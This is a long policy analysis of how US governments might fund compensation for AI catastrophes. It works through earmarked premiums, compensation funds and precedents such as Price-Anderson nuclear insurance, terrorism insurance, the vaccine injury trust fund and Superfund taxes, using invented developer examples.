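In the model, an incumbent who cares about the environment may be succeeded by someone who does not. The incumbent decides how high to set a pollution tax and whether to earmark the revenue. Earmarking makes the spending less efficient, but it stops an unsympathetic successor from using the money for things the incumbent considers a waste. The incumbent earmarks if the benefit of restricting the successor outweighs the loss of efficiency.

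Suppose an incumbent thinks she could put each dollar of premium revenue to uses worth $1, while an earmarked research fund would produce 80 cents of value and a hostile successor's spending would be worth 40 cents. If she has a 10 per cent chance of losing power before the money is spent, a dollar left in general revenue is worth 94 cents to her on average, so she doesn't earmark it. If the chance is 60 per cent, that dollar is worth only 64 cents, so she does. Earmarking is better for her once the chance of losing power exceeds one in three. This agrees with Brett and Keen's finding that green politicians are most likely to earmark when they are politically weak.

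They also found that earmarking lets such a politician set a higher tax than she otherwise would, though still lower than the full Pigouvian charge. The invented developers can illustrate this too. If the incumbent values each dollar of revenue at v dollars, she counts the lost 1 − v as part of the cost of the premium. The best premium, as she sees it, is then

1/(2 − v)

of the expected harm. If v is 1, she charges the full amount. If she expects unreserved revenue to be worth 64 cents per dollar, she charges about 74 per cent of the expected harm, and each developer's yearly risk is about 1 in 857. With an earmark worth 80 cents, she charges about 83 per cent, and the risk falls to about 1 in 913.

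For a given premium, the use of the money doesn't affect how careful developers are, as concluded earlier. But if politicians set a lower premium because they dislike where the revenue would go, an earmark could make developers more careful by making a higher premium acceptable to them. The effect would be smaller if an agency or a survey set the premium.

American AI policy seems uncertain enough for the argument to apply. White House task force officials recommended easing liability in November, so support for charging developers can't be taken for granted, and a later government might see safety research as an obstacle to the industry. But the argument also requires an earmark that a successor can't easily undo. A weak incumbent has the most reason to want such an earmark but may be the least able to make it last. A successor with enough votes could repeal it, or cut other research spending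 by the same amount.

### When a government may change its mind

A government might also need protection from its own later decisions. The working paper *Time inconsistent environmental policy and optimal delegation* gives the example of a high carbon tax that leads companies to invest in low-carbon technology. Once they have invested, the government can cut the tax to lower energy prices or win votes. Companies that expect this won't invest. Economists call such a policy time-inconsistent, because the government has a reason to abandon it later even if its aims never change.

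An AI developer could face the same problem. Suppose a more secure data centre costs an extra $1.5 billion and would lower the developer's premium by $200 million a year for ten years. Ignoring interest, the investment is worthwhile because it saves $2 billion in total. But if the developer expects the government to abolish the premium after five years, it expects to save only $1 billion and won't pay for the extra security.

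In *Time Inconsistency in Environmental Policy*, Marsiliani and Renström (2000) modelled a two-period economy in which a person elected by majority vote decides on taxes, public services and pollution reduction. They compared what she would do if she could bind herself in advance with what she would do if she couldn't but had to follow earmarking rules. The rules acted as a partial commitment, but they couldn't fully reproduce the result of a binding promise.

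Earmarking the premium for safety research might help keep it in place, because abolishing it would also cut the researchers' funding and give them a reason to resist. If the developer expected their resistance to keep the premium going for eight years, it would expect to save $1.6 billion, just enough to justify the data centre. Ergas feared this kind of lobbying, but here it would protect a useful charge. The researchers might also defend work that had stopped being useful, or press for a premium above the expected harm.

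A compensation fund would probably create a weaker lobby in years without a catastrophe, because most of the people it would pay don't yet know they will be victims. No particular group would defend revenue that went into the general budget, although the Treasury would be reluctant to lose a charge that raised billions.

The working paper on carbon taxes proposes a different remedy, adapted from monetary policy. The government would hand the decision to an environmental policymaker, much as many governments let an independent central bank set interest rates. This protects the charge directly and leaves the legislature free to spend the revenue where it does the most good. Trout's plan to set fees from regular expert surveys would give some of the same protection, as long as the legislature didn't overrule the results.

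## Could a compensation fund ever be large enough?

A fund that saved every premium would probably be far too small when a catastrophe came. In the invented example, the government collects $2.5 billion a year against a possible loss of $500 billion. If the money earns nothing, the fund takes 200 years to reach $500 billion. There is about a 63 per cent chance that one of the five developers causes the loss before then.

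### The arithmetic of saving in advance

Investing the money shortens the wait. If it earns a return of r a year above inflation, then after n years the fund holds, in billions of dollars,

2.5 × ((1 + r)ⁿ − 1) / r

At a 2 per cent return, this reaches $500 billion after about 81 years, and the chance of a loss before then falls to about 33 per cent. The return makes little difference in the first few decades:

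| Years since the start | Chance of no catastrophe so far | Fund with no return | Fund with a 2 per cent return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 95 per cent | $25 billion | $27 billion |
| 30 | 86 per cent | $75 billion | $101 billion |
| 81 | 67 per cent | $203 billion | $497 billion |
| 200 | 37 per cent | $500 billion | $6,400 billion |

For a given yearly chance of loss, the size of the loss doesn't affect how long the fund takes to fill. If the yearly chance of a loss L is q, the fair premium is qL, and a fund that earns no return needs 1/q years to save L. That is also the average wait for the loss, and a rare event has about a 63 per cent chance of happening within its average wait. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) cites an estimate that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion. At the same yearly chance, the fair premium for a loss of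 that size would be $80 billion a year, and the fund would still need 200 years.

A fair premium matches losses on average across all possible futures, but a country experiences only one. With a 2 per cent return, a catastrophe in the tenth year would leave the fund about $473 billion short. If two centuries passed without one, the fund would hold almost 13 times what it needed.

The government could charge more than the fair premium. To save $500 billion in ten years without earning a return, it would need $50 billion a year, 20 times what the fair premium would raise. But developers would take more care if the premium rose, so it would have to be 400 times the expected harm. Each developer would then spend $10 billion a year on care and another $10 billion on premiums, assuming it stayed in business. Its yearly risk of causing a catastrophe would be 1 in 20,000, so the country would be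 saving for an event that had become very unlikely.

Investors could supply the money at the start instead. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes catastrophe bonds, whose buyers put up the full amount of cover and lose it if a specified disaster happens. Until then, the developer pays them a yearly return. The article estimates that five developers paying about $10 million a year each could support $350 million to $500 million of cover, and that the market might grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years. Even $5 billion would cover only 1 per cent of the loss in the example. The cover would also be expensive, with investors demanding five to seven times the average loss by the article's estimate. A high return would be reasonable, since a catastrophe would probably also cut the value of any AI shares they owned.

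### What a trust fund's balance is worth

The table treats the fund as savings, but a US federal trust fund normally holds Treasury securities while the Treasury spends the cash. The Nuclear Waste Fund, which collected fees from nuclear power companies to dispose of spent fuel, works this way. The Department of Energy put the fund's balance, together with a small amount of unspent appropriations, at about $51.4 billion for the 2025 fiscal year.

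Suppose the AI fund holds $25 billion of these securities when a catastrophe strikes in the tenth year. To pay victims, the fund returns the securities to the Treasury, which must find $25 billion in cash. The Treasury can raise taxes, borrow from the public or cut other spending, which are the same choices it would have had without the fund. The interest on the securities doesn't change this, because the Treasury has to find that money too.

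Collecting premiums can still leave the government better prepared if it borrows less as a result. After ten years, it would owe the public $25 billion less than it otherwise would, and could borrow that amount again to pay victims. But if Congress responded to the new revenue by spending an extra $2.5 billion a year on roads, the fund's balance would still rise to $25 billion even though the government had saved nothing. Congress could also save just as much without a fund by putting the premiums into general revenue and borrowing less.

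Congress could let the fund buy shares or foreign bonds, which would be savings in the ordinary sense. Its managers would have to avoid assets that an AI catastrophe would make worthless, and sell the rest during a crisis.

A fund of Treasury securities might still get money to victims sooner. People who have lost their homes need help within days, while Congress could take months to agree on a relief bill. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, private insurers had money available by the time Pennsylvania's governor recommended that pregnant women and families with young children leave the area, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. A $25 billion fund could cover similar emergency payments while Congress dealt with the remaining $475 billion. However, the speed would come from standing authority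 to make payments, which Congress could grant without a fund.

A fund also makes the promise to victims more visible. Trout's indemnity would already oblige the government to pay, but a later Congress might try to limit it. Taking $25 billion that a law had set aside for victims would attract more attention than refusing to raise taxes for them. But legislators might come to treat $25 billion as the most that victims should get. They can also be tempted to spend the money on other things in years with few claims, especially if the balance grows well beyond the claims, as it has in the US vaccine injury fund.

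### The case for collecting first

Erdélyi and Erdélyi (2020) argued in *The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around* that AI compensation schemes should collect their money in advance. They worried that courts usually hold a company liable only for harm it could have foreseen, while some AI systems behave in ways nobody could foresee. They proposed guarantee schemes, modelled on those that protect bank depositors and insurance customers, to pay victims quickly when a lawsuit would fail or cost too much. AI companies would have to join, and riskier ones would pay more.

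A pre-funded scheme has money ready when victims need it and relies less on the taxpayer. Erdélyi and Erdélyi also thought companies would accept risk-based charges more readily if they paid in advance. A scheme that collects after a disaster would demand money from companies just when the disaster had left them in difficulty. But they noted that companies may pay in more than the scheme ever needs, that a fund costs more to run, and that having one may make companies less careful.

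They preferred pre-funding partly because they considered crises large enough to empty the schemes a "highly remote possibility". They therefore thought the schemes were unlikely to need later contributions, though they allowed that this could change. That assumption is reasonable for harms such as wrong diagnoses by medical software, which might happen many times a year and so lead to fairly predictable claims. It doesn't hold for a $500 billion loss, which would empty any fund likely to exist. Their plan for a separate scheme in each sector would make each fund even smaller.

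The worry about collecting money afterwards does apply to catastrophes. A developer that has just caused one may have no money left, and its rivals may be losing customers and investors. A yearly premium at least collects money while developers can still pay.

### How the nuclear industry pays

Congress relies mainly on money collected after a nuclear accident to pay for the damage. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, as amended, the owner of a US nuclear plant must buy $500 million of private liability insurance for each site. In 2025 the annual premium for a site with one reactor was about $1.1 million. If an accident costs more than $500 million, the owners of all the reactors in the scheme must share the excess, up to about $158 million per reactor. These payments are called retrospective premiums because owners owe them only after a loss. With 95 reactors in the scheme, they add up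 to about $15 billion. The Congressional Research Service (2025) put the total at about $16.3 billion, including the private insurance and a possible 5 per cent surcharge.

Nobody has to save the $15 billion beforehand, but collecting it would take time. Owners pay at most $24.7 million per reactor in a year, or about $2.3 billion across the industry, so victims could wait more than six years for the full amount. To pay victims sooner, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can ask Congress for the missing money or, with Congress's approval, borrow it from the Treasury (U.S. Code, 2018). The industry's later payments repay the money that Congress advanced, with interest.

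The Three Mile Island accident cost insurers about $71 million in claims and legal expenses, well within the $140 million of private cover then available, so it did not test the retrospective premiums. The worst accidents could cost far more than the scheme can raise. *The Price-Anderson Act*, a draft report for the Commission by Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues (2021), collects estimates of the costliest accident at eight US reactors, which range from about $6 billion to $57 billion in damage outside the plant, all with very low probabilities. The 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan caused $200 billion of damage, about 12 times what Price-Anderson could raise. If damage exceeds the limit, Congress has promised to review the accident and do what it thinks necessary, but no company or agency owes victims a particular sum above it.

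Price-Anderson originally worked more like Trout's scheme. The government promised up to $500 million on top of an owner's private insurance and charged a yearly fee. The full rate was $30 for every 1,000 kilowatts of a reactor's heat output. In 1977 the Commission set lower rates, down to $6, for owners whose private cover had replaced part of the federal promise. At the full rate, a reactor producing 3 million kilowatts of heat would have paid $90,000 a year. That is a fair price for $500 million of cover if the chance of a full claim is about 1 in 5,600 a year.

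The Price-Anderson fees probably went into general revenue. US agencies must pay the money they collect into the Treasury's general fund unless a law provides otherwise, and Price-Anderson does not appear to have created a separate fund. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) describes the government's net revenue as positive but modest, and Senator James McClure told the Senate in 1985 that the government had never paid "1 dime" in liability claims. This is a weak precedent for charging a fee in return for a promise to pay without building a fund, because the government never had to keep the promise.

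The federal indemnity for large reactors disappeared as private insurance and retrospective premiums grew, although it survives for small ones. Senator John Tunney argued in 1975 that the indemnity was meant to give a young industry time to build a safety record and become rich enough to cover its own risks.

The same arrangement would be much harder on AI developers, because there are so few of them. Five developers splitting a $500 billion loss would owe $100 billion each. If the one responsible went bankrupt, the other four would owe $125 billion each. Suppose the Treasury paid the victims immediately and charged those four 2 per cent interest above inflation. If each repaid $12.5 billion a year, they would clear the debt in a little over 11 years. For a company of Anthropic's size, each year's payment would take more than a third of annual revenue at the early 2026 rate.

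Developers would probably demand a limit on what they could owe. A representative of the nuclear insurers told a Senate hearing in 2002 that, without such a limit, very few utilities would accept responsibility for an accident on the other side of the country. A limit would again leave taxpayers with part of the loss.

### Recovering the money from insurance customers

The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act also leaves most of the funding until after a loss. Congress passed it after terrorism cover almost vanished following the attacks of 11 September 2001. If an attack causes enough damage and the Treasury Secretary certifies it as terrorism, each insurer first pays its own share of its losses, and the government then pays part of the rest. The government charges insurers nothing in advance. It can recover money later, and in some cases must, through a surcharge on commercial insurance policies,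 a process known as recoupment.

Recoupment can draw on a very large number of payers. If the government spent $20 billion after a terrorist attack, it could recover $2 billion a year for ten years through a surcharge on insurance bought by businesses across the country. But a business would pay the surcharge whether or not it had protected its own buildings. That matters less for terrorism, because the businesses don't cause the attacks. For AI, a surcharge on everyone who buys insurance would not hold developers responsible. A surcharge on developers would in effect be a retrospective premium, and it would encourage care only if each developer's share depended on how risky it had been.

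No certified attack has ever triggered the programme, according to *Full Senate Passes Measure to Reauthorize Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop* (Hemenway, 2026), so recoupment is untested too. Trout's case for the terrorism and nuclear programmes is instead that they got more companies to buy private insurance, which leaves less for the government to pay.

The terrorism programme expires at the end of 2027 unless Congress renews it. The House voted 373 to 15 in June 2026 to extend it by seven years, according to ABA Banking Journal's *House advances ABA-backed bill to reauthorize Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026). The House bill would also raise one of the loss thresholds from $5 million to $10 million, starting in 2029. The Senate passed its own extension, to 2034, on 28 September. *Senate passes TRIA extension as House-Senate differences await resolution* (Rosanes, 2026) reports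 that the two bills set different thresholds, and neither appears to have become law by December. An AI scheme that relied on future repayments could face the same repeated votes. Trout recommends an expiry date for his programme so that it doesn't outlive its usefulness.

### Making rivals pay

Friedman's proposal, shared residual liability, would apply retrospective premiums to AI without a government indemnity. If a frontier developer caused a catastrophe and could not pay for all the damage, the other developers would have to cover the rest. Riskier developers would owe larger shares.

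If each of the five developers has $131 billion to lose, the one that causes the $500 billion loss pays its $131 billion, and the other four owe about $92 billion each. That is less than each of them has, but other creditors would have claims on the same money, and a catastrophe could make investors abandon the whole industry.

Friedman mainly wants to get developers to watch one another. In the example, the risks from a developer's four rivals cost it about $369 million a year on average, so it has a reason to share safety tools, demand audits or press a reckless rival to slow down. Friedman suggests an explicit exemption from antitrust law so that the companies could make safety agreements without fear of prosecution.

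The developer deciding how careful to be would still lose only $131 billion from its own catastrophe. The rest of the loss would affect its decision only through pressure from rivals, who would need to know what was happening inside its laboratories. A premium that tracked risk accurately would give the developer a direct incentive to be careful. But if the government estimated the risks badly and rivals could judge them better, Friedman's approach might work better than a premium.

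Setting the shares would also require a measure of risk. Friedman suggests a formula based on computing power, model size and AI revenue. Like Trout's fee, this would reward a developer more for being small than for being careful.

Developers have the most reason to avoid causing a catastrophe if their rivals pay only after the responsible company has run out of money. But Friedman points out that bankruptcy might destroy a company close to a major safety breakthrough, or pass its staff and technology to a more reckless one. He suggests that rivals could pay earlier and the responsible company could repay them over time. He acknowledges that none of this would matter much if courts rarely held developers liable.

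### Losses that nobody could pay

None of these arrangements could compensate victims of a catastrophe that kills everyone. Trout concedes that even a government would be judgment-proof in that case, but the premium is supposed to cover that risk too. Suppose that half of the expected harm in the example came from human extinction. The government would then collect $1.25 billion a year for losses it could never compensate. Charging that money would still give developers a reason to be careful, but there would be no reason to save it for victims.

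A survivable catastrophe could also reduce the government's ability to pay. Trout and colleagues warn that one causing only about $100 billion of direct damage could reduce economic output by several trillion dollars if it set off a slowdown and insurers withdrew cover. Tax revenue would then fall just as claims arrived. In a disaster on the scale of the coronavirus pandemic, most taxpayers would also be victims, so they would largely be paying for their own compensation. The government could still help by moving money from people who had lost little to those who had lost most.

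### The losses a fund could cover

A fund is most useful for losses that private insurers won't cover but that a few years of premiums could repay. Suppose the fund holds $25 billion after ten years and can borrow from the Treasury at 2 per cent above inflation. If premiums stay at $2.5 billion a year and go entirely to repaying the debt, the fund could cope with losses as follows:

| Loss in the tenth year | Amount borrowed | Time to repay |
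|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | None | None |
| $50 billion | $25 billion | 11 years |
| $100 billion | $75 billion | 46 years |
| $500 billion | $475 billion | Never |

For the largest loss, interest alone would be $9.5 billion a year, almost four times the premium revenue. The same problem would arise with any loss whose annual probability was well below the interest rate, because a fair premium would not cover the interest on the cost.

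The table is optimistic, since premium revenue would fall if the catastrophe closed some developers, and the fund would have nothing left for a second loss. It suggests that the fund could handle losses of up to about $50 billion. After a $100 billion loss, it could repay the Treasury only slowly, and after a $500 billion loss, it could cover little more than emergency payments. Victims of a loss that large would depend on the government's ability to tax and borrow, and on whatever it could recover from the surviving developers. A compensation fund would therefore have little reason to keep growing beyond a few tens of billions of dollars, which it would reach in 10 to 20 years.

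## What does the vaccine injury trust fund show?

The US Vaccine Injury Compensation Trust Fund has received an earmarked tax since 1988. In November 2025 it held about $4.7 billion, roughly 15 times its yearly spending. Claimants still generally waited two to three years for a decision, because there were too few people to judge the claims. Congress has also never raised the limits on awards.

### The 1986 bargain

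In the late 1970s and 1980s, public fears about vaccine safety led to many lawsuits against manufacturers and doctors. Some manufacturers left the market and the others raised their prices, according to *Federal Vaccine Injury Compensation Programs* (2026), a brief from KFF, a US health policy organization. Congress feared shortages, so in 1986 it protected manufacturers from most lawsuits and gave injured people another way to claim compensation.

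Anyone who wants more than $1,000 for an injury from a covered vaccine must first petition a federal court office. The petitioner doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. The government publishes a table that lists injuries and how soon after vaccination each must begin. If an injury matches the table, the court presumes that the vaccine caused it unless someone proves another cause. Otherwise, the petitioner must show that the vaccine more likely than not caused it. The programme usually pays the petitioner's lawyer even when the claim fails.

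Manufacturers still have some legal risk, because a petitioner can reject the court's decision and sue, or withdraw the petition if the court hasn't decided after 240 days. But the law generally bars lawsuits over unavoidable side effects, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Vaccine Injury Compensation Program and the Office of Special Masters* (2026).

### From the tax to the award

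The tax is 75 cents for each disease that a dose prevents. The combined vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella prevents three, so the tax on it is $2.25.

Only part of the $2.25 tax reaches the fund. Under the U.S. Code's *Internal Revenue Code § 9510* (2013), the Treasury credits the fund with "net revenues", meaning the vaccine tax minus the income tax the government loses because of it. A company that pays more vaccine tax has less left for wages and profits, so the government collects less tax on those. GAO's *Vaccine Injury Trust Fund* (2000), a report by Congress's audit agency, put this deduction at a standard 25 per cent. At that rate, about $1.69 of the $2.25 goes to the fund and 56 cents to general revenue.

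GAO traced the vaccine tax revenue from 1988 to September 1999. The tax raised just over $1.8 billion, of which $456 million went to general revenue and $1.37 billion to the fund. The fund spent only about $347 million on claims and administration and lent the remaining $1 billion to the Treasury in exchange for securities. With $435 million of interest, its balance came to $1.46 billion.

That balance has since more than tripled. KFF gives these figures for the year to 30 September 2025:

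| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Vaccine tax | $131 million |
| Interest | $169 million |
| Refunds of money transferred to agencies | $63 million |
| Total income | $363 million |
| Total spending | $314 million |
| Balance at the end of the year | $4.66 billion |

Two months later, the balance was $4.70 billion, according to *Overview and Updates of the National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program (VICP)* (Rizek, 2025), a presentation by an official who helps run the programme. Tax receipts can change a lot from year to year. The Treasury's accounts, *Vaccine Injury Trust Fund* (2024), show $242 million of vaccine tax and $156 million of interest for the previous year.

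In 2025, the tax covered 42 per cent of the fund's spending, and interest covered most of the rest. General taxpayers ultimately pay that interest, so an earmarked fund can come to depend on them, although here they had the use of the fund's cash for many years.

By September 2025, the programme had made 12,409 payments worth $4.89 billion, an average of about $394,000. It had decided 25,026 petitions and found 48 per cent of them eligible. Rizek classes compensation as mandatory spending and administration as discretionary spending. Only the discretionary spending needs a new vote each year.

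### The clause that cuts off deposits

Section 9510 allows the fund to pay only for compensation and for up to $9.5 million a year in administrative costs. In 1998, Congress added an unusual penalty that bars the Treasury from crediting the fund with any more of the vaccine tax if the fund ever pays for anything else.

Suppose a spending bill took $100 million from the fund to repair highways. The fund would lose the $100 million and all its future tax revenue, which at the 2025 rate is $131 million a year. The highway bill couldn't waive the penalty, because under the clause officials must ignore any permission that isn't in tax law. Anyone who wanted to divert the money would have to persuade the committees that write tax law as well as those that write spending bills.

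The penalty would hurt claimants more than the legislators who diverted the money. Manufacturers would still owe the tax, and the revenue would stay in the general fund. The clause therefore deters only a Congress that wants the compensation programme to survive, and any Congress can amend the section. The clause also doesn't stop the Treasury from borrowing the fund's cash, because the fund is investing that cash in Treasury securities, which it still owns.

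The government may have applied the limit on administrative spending loosely. The limit was $6 million until 1998, but GAO found that Congress had been letting agencies take about $7.8 million a year, and $9.4 million from 1996. For 2026, OpenOMB's *Vaccine Injury Compensation Program Trust Fund*, a copy of a federal spending approval, lists $15.2 million for administration. Counsel Stack's *Vaccine Injury Compensation Trust Fund*, an online copy of the section, lists no amendment since 2000 that could have raised the limit. It is unclear how officials reconcile the $15.2 million with the limit. If they overlook payments above it, the clause protects the fund less than its wording suggests.

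### Why claimants wait

The judges of the US Court of Federal Claims appoint "special masters" to decide the petitions, but the law allows only eight. At the end of September 2025, they had more than 3,400 petitions pending, or about 425 each. They had received 1,301 during the year, 62 per cent more than a decade earlier, and closed about as many. At that pace, clearing the backlog would take about 2.6 years, which fits Rizek's estimate that most claims take two to three years. Rizek also noted that this is faster than other injury lawsuits.

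A larger balance wouldn't shorten the wait. To shorten it, Congress would have to allow more special masters and appropriate more money for the government's medical reviewers and lawyers, who also work on each petition. Paying the award takes little time by comparison. According to Rizek, the Treasury's target for processing a payment is three days.

The limits on awards have not changed since Congress created the programme in 1986. The family of someone killed by a vaccine receives $250,000, and an injured person can receive medical costs, lost earnings and up to $250,000 for pain and suffering. Inflation has since reduced the value of these sums by about two-thirds. Part of the surplus is money that victims would have received if Congress had linked the limits to prices.

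Revenue from the tax also rises with the number of doses, regardless of what the injuries cost. GAO found that an old version of the whooping cough vaccine and the oral polio vaccine accounted for about 88 per cent of injury payments by the end of 1999. Safer versions were already replacing both. Congress also kept adding vaccines to the programme, and each dose brought in 75 cents for every disease it protected against, even if the vaccine caused almost no injuries.

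In 2000, GAO suggested several ways to slow the growth of the fund's balance, including a lower tax and easier rules for compensation. But even with the surplus, higher awards would cost the government money, because the Treasury has already spent the cash.

### The 2026 modernization bill

On 14 July 2026, Lloyd Doggett, a Democrat, and Lloyd Smucker, a Republican, introduced a bill to change most of these rules. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Vaccine Injury Compensation Modernization Act of 2025* (2026), the text of the bill, would make these changes:

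| Rule | Current law | Bill |
|---|---|---|
| Tax per disease prevented | $0.75 | $2.20 |
| Award for a death | $250,000 | $600,000 |
| Limit for pain and suffering | $250,000 | $600,000 |
| Number of special masters | At most 8 | At least 10 |
| Time to file a petition | 3 years | 5 years |

The bill would also cover vaccines against COVID-19, shingles and several other diseases. Its sponsors said the higher tax would give the programme adequate resources (Office of Rep. Lloyd Doggett, *New Bipartisan Legislation to Modernize Vaccine Injury Compensation*, 2026).

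If manufacturers sold as many doses as in 2025, the new rate would raise about $384 million a year, enough to cover all of the programme's 2025 spending without any interest income. Higher awards and newly covered vaccines would use up some of the extra money. The bill does less about the staff shortage. Ten special masters working at the 2025 pace would close about 1,630 petitions a year. If people kept filing 1,300 a year, clearing the backlog would take more than ten years, and the bill would let more people file. It would also require the health and justice departments to estimate the cost of clearing the backlog, but it doesn't provide that money or raise the $9.5 million limit on administrative spending.

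The proposed limits of $600,000 would still be worth less than $250,000 was in 1986. Linking awards to inflation from the start would avoid the need for a new law every few decades. Such laws are hard to pass, and KFF notes that a similar bill, last introduced in 2022–2023, did not advance.

AVAC (2026), a coalition that promotes adult vaccination, supports the new bill. In September, PRIA's bill-tracking page, *Vaccine Injury Compensation Modernization Act of 2026*, still listed the bill as introduced, with Smucker as its only co-sponsor. It doesn't appear to have become law by December. Unless Congress passes it before the session ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

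### Spending the surplus on research

GAO's 2000 report also raised the possibility of using the fund to monitor vaccine injuries and study whether vaccines cause particular harms. Daniel Salmon, Walter Orenstein, Stanley Plotkin and Robert Chen revived the idea in the New England Journal of Medicine in 2024, proposing to spend the fund's money on vaccine-safety research. Trials before approval can't settle every safety question, because some side effects are too rare to detect until millions of people have received a vaccine.

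Research that leads to a safer vaccine can prevent injuries and save the fund money for decades. The fund's history gives some support for this. From 1992 to 1998, people filed 311 injury claims over the old whooping cough vaccine and 6 over its replacement, though the old one was much more widely used for most of that time.

Research could also make compensation decisions fairer. GAO found that people whose injuries weren't on the table won about half as often as people whose injuries were, partly because there was too little medical evidence to prove the cause. Better studies would help the court tell injuries caused by a vaccine from those that happened to follow one.

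The simplest objection is that people already hurt by vaccines have a stronger claim to the money than researchers. Congress could use the surplus to raise the limits on awards before paying for any studies. The fund's regular income could also support less new spending than its balance suggests. In 2025 it took in $49 million more than it spent, so a research programme costing $50 million a year would have used up the whole difference.

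The fund might also need its reserve. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, has argued for compensating people with autism, although no credible evidence links autism to vaccines. KFF reports concerns that covering such a common condition could make the fund insolvent. At the average size so far, the $4.7 billion reserve would cover about 12,000 more awards, slightly fewer than the programme has paid in its history.

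Letting the health department decide which possible injuries to investigate could also cause trouble. The health secretary is the official opponent in every petition, so claimants might suspect the department of avoiding studies that would help them win.

Paying for research from the fund would trigger the clause that cuts off deposits, so Congress would first have to amend section 9510, which it doesn't appear to have done. The 2026 bill would almost triple the tax but would not add research to the permitted uses.

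### A programme with no tax of its own

Congress created the Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program in 2005 for vaccines, drugs and other products used in public health emergencies. Companies again receive protection from lawsuits, but no tax funds the compensation. The programme depends on money that Congress approves each year, and KFF found little public information on how much, if any, it has in reserve.

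By 1 March 2026, the countermeasures programme had received 14,733 claims, about three-quarters of them over COVID-19 vaccines. It had decided 7,423 and found 135 of those (1.8 per cent) eligible. It had paid 81 people just over $13 million in total, most of them less than $10,000 each. mctlaw's *Congress Urged to Pass the Vaccine Injury Compensation Modernization Act* (2026) reported 6,562 COVID-19 claims still pending in July. The law firm represents claimants, and one of its lawyers helped draft the bill, but the article cites government data and the bill's sponsors gave a similar number.

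The comparison is weak evidence that victims do much better when a tax is reserved for them, because the programmes also have different rules, which a dedicated tax would not change. Claimants in the countermeasures programme face a higher standard of proof and usually have no table of presumed injuries. They must also pay their own lawyers and can't appeal to a court.

The vaccine injury trust fund could probably have paid claims for COVID-19 vaccine injuries. Americans received more than 670 million doses between December 2020 and May 2023. A 75-cent tax on each dose would have raised about $500 million, of which roughly $375 million would have gone to the fund after the usual deduction. If successful claims had been as common as for ordinary vaccines, at 1.89 per million doses, there would have been about 1,270 awards, costing roughly $500 million at the historical average. The fund could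 have covered the difference of roughly $125 million from its balance.

The countermeasures programme is closer to what an AI scheme would face in one important respect, because it was built for small emergencies and then received thousands of claims from a single event within a few years. KFF mentions a proposal to replace it with a pre-funded system that would expand automatically in a pandemic. Such a system would also need staff and rules that could expand with it.

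### What carries over to AI

Vaccine injuries are separate events. From 2006 to 2024, the programme found about 560 petitions a year eligible. If injuries occur independently, chance alone would usually change that number by only about 4 per cent from one year to the next. A tax can easily keep up with such steady claims, and could do so just as easily if AI caused a steady stream of small injuries. But the vaccine fund's record is little evidence of whether a fund could cope with a sudden $500 billion loss.

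One rule in section 9510 would be disastrous for victims of an AI catastrophe if an AI fund copied it. The vaccine fund can pay claims only from its own balance, and if the money runs out, it must pay them in full in the order in which the court settles them. An AI fund with the same rule and $25 billion saved would pay the first 5 per cent of a $500 billion loss. Everyone else would wait for new premiums, and at $2.5 billion a year the last victims would wait 190 years. Trout's indemnity would not be limited to a fund's balance. If Congress also wanted a fund, it would need to leave this rule out.

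The "net revenues" rule could apply directly to AI premiums, since developers that pay them would have less profit to tax. With the same 25 per cent deduction, $2.5 billion of premiums would add less than $1.9 billion a year to a compensation fund or research budget.

The AI premium is supposed to reward developers for being careful. The vaccine tax doesn't reward care, because a manufacturer that makes a safer vaccine against the same diseases pays the same tax. The US switched from the old whooping cough vaccine to a safer one for other reasons. The federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which buys about half of US vaccines, recommended the safer version in 1997 and stopped buying the old one.

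The tax is flat because, as health officials told GAO, they couldn't set rates according to risk with reasonable precision, even with more than ten years of claims and dose counts for each vaccine. An agency pricing AI catastrophes would have no claims to learn from. It could still base a premium on expert surveys, as Trout proposes, but its rates would probably be much less accurate than risk-based vaccine rates would have been.

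The vaccine fund also shows how much a compensation scheme depends on its staff. If an AI catastrophe produced a million claims, an office closing 1,300 a year would need about 770 years. Congress could decide in advance which losses to presume an AI system caused, much as the vaccine table does for injuries, and set standard payments that rise with prices. It could also let the agency hire as many staff as the claims required without a new law. These preparations would cost little compared with the premiums and would be useful even if the government never built a fund.

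## What do the Superfund taxes show?

Superfund, the US programme for cleaning up toxic waste, ran out of tax money, which is the opposite of the vaccine fund's problem. Its taxes expired at the end of 1995, and it had spent all the receipts by September 2003. Clean-ups continued on general revenue. Congress revived two of the taxes in 2021 and 2022 but soon cut the programme's general funding, and much of the new tax revenue therefore replaced general revenue.

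### Who pays for a toxic site

A 1980 law makes companies pay for cleaning up the sites they polluted. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) looks for whoever produced or transported the waste, or owned or ran the site, and asks them to do the work or pay for it. If they refuse, the agency can clean up the site and sue them for the cost. But some of these companies have gone bankrupt, and others never had enough money. The law provided a trust fund for such sites, and Congress filled it by taxing industry (Congressional Research Service, *The Hazardous Substance Superfund Trust Fund*, 2025).

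The first taxes fell on crude oil, imported petroleum products and 42 basic chemicals, because Congress considered petrochemicals and other commercial chemicals common sources of contamination. In 1986 it extended the taxes to imported products made from those chemicals and added a tax of 0.12 per cent on corporate income above $2 million.

None of these taxes depended on what a company did with its waste. At the 1995 rate, a company that made 100,000 tons of acetylene a year owed $487,000, whether it stored the waste safely or poured it into a river. A bank with $102 million of taxable income owed $120,000, although it made no toxic waste. The chemical tax gave a manufacturer some reason to make less acetylene, but none to take more care with the waste from each ton.

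Companies were liable for their own sites, which gave them a reason to take care, but that reason was weaker for a company that might be bankrupt before anyone found the waste. Supporters argued that the taxes collected money from likely polluters while those companies could still pay, which is also an argument for an AI premium. Critics pointed out that a company could pay both the tax and the cleanup of its own site, and so pay more than its pollution cost.

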